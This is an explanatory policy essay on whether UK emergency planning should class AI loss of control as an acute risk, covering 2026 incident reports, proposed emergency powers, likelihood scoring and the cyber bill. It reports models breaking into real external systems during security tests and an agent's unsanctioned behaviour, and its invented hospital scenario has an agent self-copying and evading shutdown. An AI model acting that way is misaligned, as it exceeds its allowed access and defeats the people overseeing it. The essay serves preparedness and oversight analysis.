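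Two other works support planning for AI emergencies without taking a position on the UK's categories. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue that comprehensive response protocols could reduce the harm from loss of control. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), written for the United States, proposes that AI providers notify a government agency about incidents and let it help revise their safety procedures. A government could follow the advice in both works and still call AI a chronic risk.

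### Slow harm or sudden events

The government's best argument for classing AI as a chronic risk is an analogy with climate change. The register covers the sudden damage from climate change through its entries for floods, heatwaves and wildfires. It also has entries for cyber attacks and biological weapons, through which AI could do sudden damage. Many of the other AI harms in the Chronic Risks Analysis, such as biased decisions and job losses, are gradual.

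The analogy works for misuse, where a person carries out the attack and AI makes it easier, but less well when no person intends the harm. Several organisations reported such cases in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

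The government has also had an AI incident. *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026), by the consultancy Public Digital, describes AISI's report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during routine cyber testing. Public Digital praised AISI for its openness.

These were discrete events that someone had to notice and stop, so they fit the definition of an acute risk except in scale, which fell far short of a national emergency. They also happened in tests of hacking ability, where models are more likely to break into something than they would be in office work. The incidents are good evidence that AI can cause harm suddenly and without an attacker, but much weaker evidence of how bad such an event could get.

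They also fall between two kinds of entry in the register. Cyber attack entries cover attackers with intentions, and technical failure entries cover systems that have stopped working. An agent that breaks into a network while pursuing its task has no hostile human behind it, and it is still working.

### Where planning for common consequences stops

The government can reply that it plans for effects, whatever their cause. A hospital's generator would work just as well if an AI agent had caused the blackout. The government also has an established response to cyber incidents. POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes a severity scale used by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the top category of which is a "national cyber emergency". The NCSC put 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review into the top three categories. Its staff would presumably respond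 to a serious intrusion before they knew whether a person or an AI agent was behind it.

This answer is strong on treating the effects but weaker on stopping the cause. Defenders can respond to human attackers by blocking accounts, repairing the flaw and restoring systems from backups. They would do the same against an AI agent, but they might also need the developer to cut off access to the model, hand over its activity logs and explain what it can do. If the agent is running on rented servers, the owner of the servers also has to act.

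CLTR's proposed powers are meant to fill that gap. Shaffer Shane told TIME that ministers who needed action within hours might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". Ministers do have some general powers, such as the power to make temporary regulations in a serious emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Shaffer Shane objected that laws 20 or 50 years old were never intended for this kind of technology.

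Even a new law might not be enough. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the UK has no developer of general-purpose AI models of its own. An emergency order would therefore probably go to a company in the United States or China. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, the developer cannot withdraw copies people already have.

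A power over data centres avoids part of this problem because the buildings are in Britain. But it would not stop copies running abroad, and it could disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on the same data centre as the AI system. The 2026 register rates accidental disruption to data infrastructure 4 for impact, and a minister who used the kill switch could cause similar disruption deliberately. In September 2026, peers also called for emergency powers of this kind. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) also says in its headline that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology.

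Planning for common consequences covers a large part of the response to an AI emergency, probably most of what local responders would do. It leaves out containment, which is mainly a job for central government and the companies involved.

### Could officials write and score the scenario?

The events and numbers below are invented for illustration. A company uses an AI agent to maintain software for 40 hospitals. The agent copies itself to outside servers, and after staff shut down the original, the copies keep changing patient systems. The table uses the register's scales but shows only two of the many impact measures.

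| Field | Illustrative entry | Can officials fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Agent copies itself and keeps working after staff switch it off | Yes, with some help from the 2026 incidents |
| Risk owner | Health department for patients, another body for the agent | Partly, since someone must decide who leads |
| Deaths | 60, from delayed treatment (score 3) | Yes, by comparison with cyber attacks on hospitals |
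| Cost | £400 million (score 3) | Yes, in the same way |
| Likelihood | Blank | No, because there is no agreed basis |
| Time until containment | Five days | No, this is a guess |
| Response needed | Paper records, diverted ambulances, orders to the developer and server owners | Yes, but the orders depend on legal powers |
| Recovery | Rebuild systems from clean backups | Only if people regain control |

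The government's best argument against an entry is that the likelihood is hard to estimate. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of loss of control at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Over five years, the chances are about 0.5%, 4.9% and 22.6%, which score 2, 3 and 4. The score would depend mostly on which expert officials believed. The right assessment period is also unclear. Loss of control would be assessed over five years because it is not a malicious attack, but AI changes at least as quickly as the malicious risks, which are assessed over two.

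Australian researchers have nevertheless tried to produce such estimates with the UK's method. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, reports the views of 64 experts in AI and governance on five threats to Australia. The experts put the chance that loss of control would cause at least moderate harm within five years at 10–20%. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs. On the UK scale, that is a likelihood score of 4, the same as for a pandemic, and the article describes the two risks as comparable in likelihood and consequence.

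That comparison has two weaknesses. First, the Australian percentage covers every outcome from about ten deaths upwards, whereas the UK's score for a pandemic is for a scenario with up to 840,000 deaths. The chance of a loss of control on that scale must be lower, possibly far lower, than the chance of one that kills at least ten people. Even if both risks were in the top impact band, they would not be comparable, because that band has no upper limit. Second, people who study AI risk for a living may be more worried about it than other experts.

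The choice of time window can also change a score. The same experts put the chance of serious harm from people gaining access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with building bioweapons, at 40–50% over five years, which would score 5. The UK assesses malicious risks over two years. If the yearly chance is constant, the two-year chance is about 18–24%, which would score 4.

Officials could still add an entry and give its score a low confidence rating. They could also publish it without a score, as the government has done before. CLTR pointed out that the 2023 register gave no public scores for an attack on a NATO member or for conventional or nuclear attacks on the UK. Better data may also come from a prototype "observatory" that CLTR has been developing to detect real cases of AI systems escaping control.

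The most extreme version of the scenario is harder to plan for. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from cases in which it would be "impossible". Officials can write a response plan for the first kind. For the second, Gruetzemacher argues for immediate investment in resilience, to limit what an AI system could attack. This is slow work on policy and infrastructure, and it fits the government's definition of a chronic risk quite well. An acute entry would therefore be most useful for serious incidents that people can still contain, and least useful for the catastrophe that worries some of the critics most.

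### What an entry would change

The clearest gain would be that a named public body would have to own and maintain the scenario. The department's separate AI risk register also assigns owners, but the public cannot see who they are. Local resilience forums would see the scenario if it were in the classified assessment, and hospitals and businesses could learn what to prepare for from an entry in the public register.

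An entry in the register would probably make exercises more likely, though not certain, because officials test the country's capabilities against the scenarios they already have. CLTR complained in 2023 that the register left out most preparedness measures, and asked the government to assign each action to a department with a deadline. It also wanted a clearer check on whether anyone followed up the lessons from exercises. These complaints were about risks that already had entries, which suggests that an entry alone does not ensure preparation.

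Reclassifying AI would not change ministers' legal powers. Only Parliament can give ministers the power to direct an AI company, and it can do so whatever the register contains. On this point, the government can fairly call the dispute about categories a distraction.

Publishing a scenario could also show attackers which systems are weak. The government already manages this risk for terrorism and cyber attacks by keeping the details in the classified version, so it is not much of a reason to leave AI out of both the public and classified versions.

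### The October 2026 announcement and the cyber bill

For most of 2026 the government resisted putting AI into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 5 February, MPs proposed amendments about reporting AI risks. The government replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would put "undue priority" on one source of risk (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). In the Lords on 14 July, the day the new register came out, a minister defended keeping the bill narrow, saying "We regulate only where we must" (Westminster Brief). *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that other members complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill.

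The government's position changed on 12 October, when the Cabinet Office announced work with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It said a major incident could play out "quicker and wider" than those governments are designed to handle. It also said it would explore changes to the bill and the wider rules to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including loss of control, and look at how organisations could report near misses.

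In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Narayan (2026) promised a "specialist capability" for major incidents. The minister said that when AI agents cause serious harm, government must be able to find out quickly what went wrong, contain the risk and support the people affected. But Narayan called these "first steps" and said that officials were still developing the plans, which largely confirms the critics' claims about preparedness. Narayan also mentioned work with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, which suggests that AISI cannot take that access for granted.

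The government then went further than its announcement and moved well away from its "technology-agnostic" position of February. Within days, according to Smith, it tabled a new clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

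Smith objected that the clause was too broad and that Parliament would have only about a day to examine it. Britain depends on foreign models, and new rules could delay them. Smith cited Centre for the Governance of AI research which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK figure reflects existing rules, so it is weak evidence of what the new clause would do. Delays could still do harm, because defenders need these models too. In two government pilots that Narayan described, officials used advanced AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments.

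The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Under the bill, regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. They would also have to report some security breaches that didn't interrupt services, which could include some near misses. These deadlines seem reasonable for most cyber attacks, but if an incident spreads in hours, the first report could arrive after the best chance to contain it.

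Some of those who wanted more protection are also dissatisfied with the bill. In November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee said the government's legislative programme was "not keeping pace" with the problems the committee had found (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

With the October measures, the government accepted that AI agents could cause a major incident, that it might differ from other emergencies, and that it needs plans for one. It did not reclassify AI as an acute risk. As Smith describes it, the new clause would provide powers to inspect and test, but not an emergency shutdown power of the kind Sobel proposed. Officials are now planning for a sudden event that has no entry of its own in the public register. They update the classified assessment on a rolling basis, so they could turn those plans into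 an acute scenario without waiting for the bill.
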